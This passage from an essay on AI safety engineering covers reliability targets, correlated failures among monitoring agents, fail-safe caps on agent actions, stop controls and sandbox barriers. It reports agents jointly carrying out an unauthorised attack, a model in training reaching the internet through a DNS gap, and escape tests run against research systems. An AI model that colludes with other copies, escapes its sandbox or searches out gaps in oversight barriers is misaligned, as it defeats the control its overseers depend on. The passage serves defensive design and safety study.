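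Another reader suggests making models very reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting certain attacks in 99.99% of single responses. Byrnes compares this to testing a car only on a warm, dry indoor track. The car may be 99.99% reliable there and still fail in cold rain. This is a good argument against applying the 99.99% figure to every use of the model, but a company that uses an agent only to sort invoices can keep the agent's working conditions close to those of the test.

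Redundancy is a third possibility. One reader proposes that if 99.9% of an AI system's copies behave well, they could monitor the rest, much as institutions function despite some unreliable people. This only works if the copies fail independently, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one unauthorised attack. Agents that can exchange messages may be even more likely to fail together than parts with a shared defect, because one agent's idea can spread to others that would not have had it.

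Even if monitors did not communicate, shared weaknesses would limit the benefit of adding more of them. If two monitors each miss 1 in 100 dangerous actions and a tenth of those misses are shared, the beta-factor model used for reactor pumps implies that both will miss about 1 in 900, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their misses were independent. A monitor built on rule-based software should share fewer weaknesses with a language-model monitor than a second language-model monitor would.

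Byrnes also argues that gradual progress doesn't make trial and error safe. A successful test of a small bomb would not show that a large one won't ignite the atmosphere. This comparison fits failures that appear only above some level of ability and can't be undone. It fits everyday agent failures less well, because a developer who finds that an agent sometimes issues the wrong refund can correct it and try again.

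### Limiting the damage from a failure

If nobody can show that an agent will fail rarely enough, its designers can try to make each failure less harmful. Koessler and colleagues list *fail-safe design*, which means designing a system so that its failures do little harm, among the principles that should guide AI safeguards alongside risk estimates. An airline could make its payment system block any refund above $500 until a supervisor approves it. If an agent handled 10,000 refunds a month and wrongly approved 1 in 200, the 50 errors would cost at most $25,000 a month. The airline could then use the average error rate to decide whether the agent was worth using.

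A cap on each refund does not limit the total amount refunded. If a software update made every copy of the agent approve every request, 10,000 wrong refunds could cost $5 million. The airline would need a second limit on total refunds per day, enforced outside the agents. The damage from other failures is harder to limit. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it can't recall private records that an agent has sent to strangers.

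Stopping an agent can also limit harm if stopping is safe. An agent that is writing a report can be stopped with little harm, but one interrupted halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable. Designers therefore need to give such agents a safe state to return to, like the red lights on the Gothenburg railway.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection intended to limit the consequences if one fails. One of them is a central control that can stop the output of models in research within 35 seconds of a command, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. An agent that took two actions per second could take 70 more in that time, on top of the many it could have taken before anyone noticed a problem. The 35-second figure measures only response time, so the company would also need to know how often the control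 fails to work at all.

Barriers and stop controls are better candidates for numerical targets than agents, because each has a defined job. Developers could apply the rule of three to a barrier's record of blocked attempts if agents tried routes at random, but agents can search for gaps. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet through a gap in the DNS settings. Once an agent finds such a gap, the barrier may fail every time, however many ordinary attempts it blocked before.

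OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems. These tests are far more informative than random attempts because they resemble the search for weaknesses that the barriers have to withstand. They can't show how well the barriers would hold against a more capable model, so OpenAI would have to repeat them with each new one.
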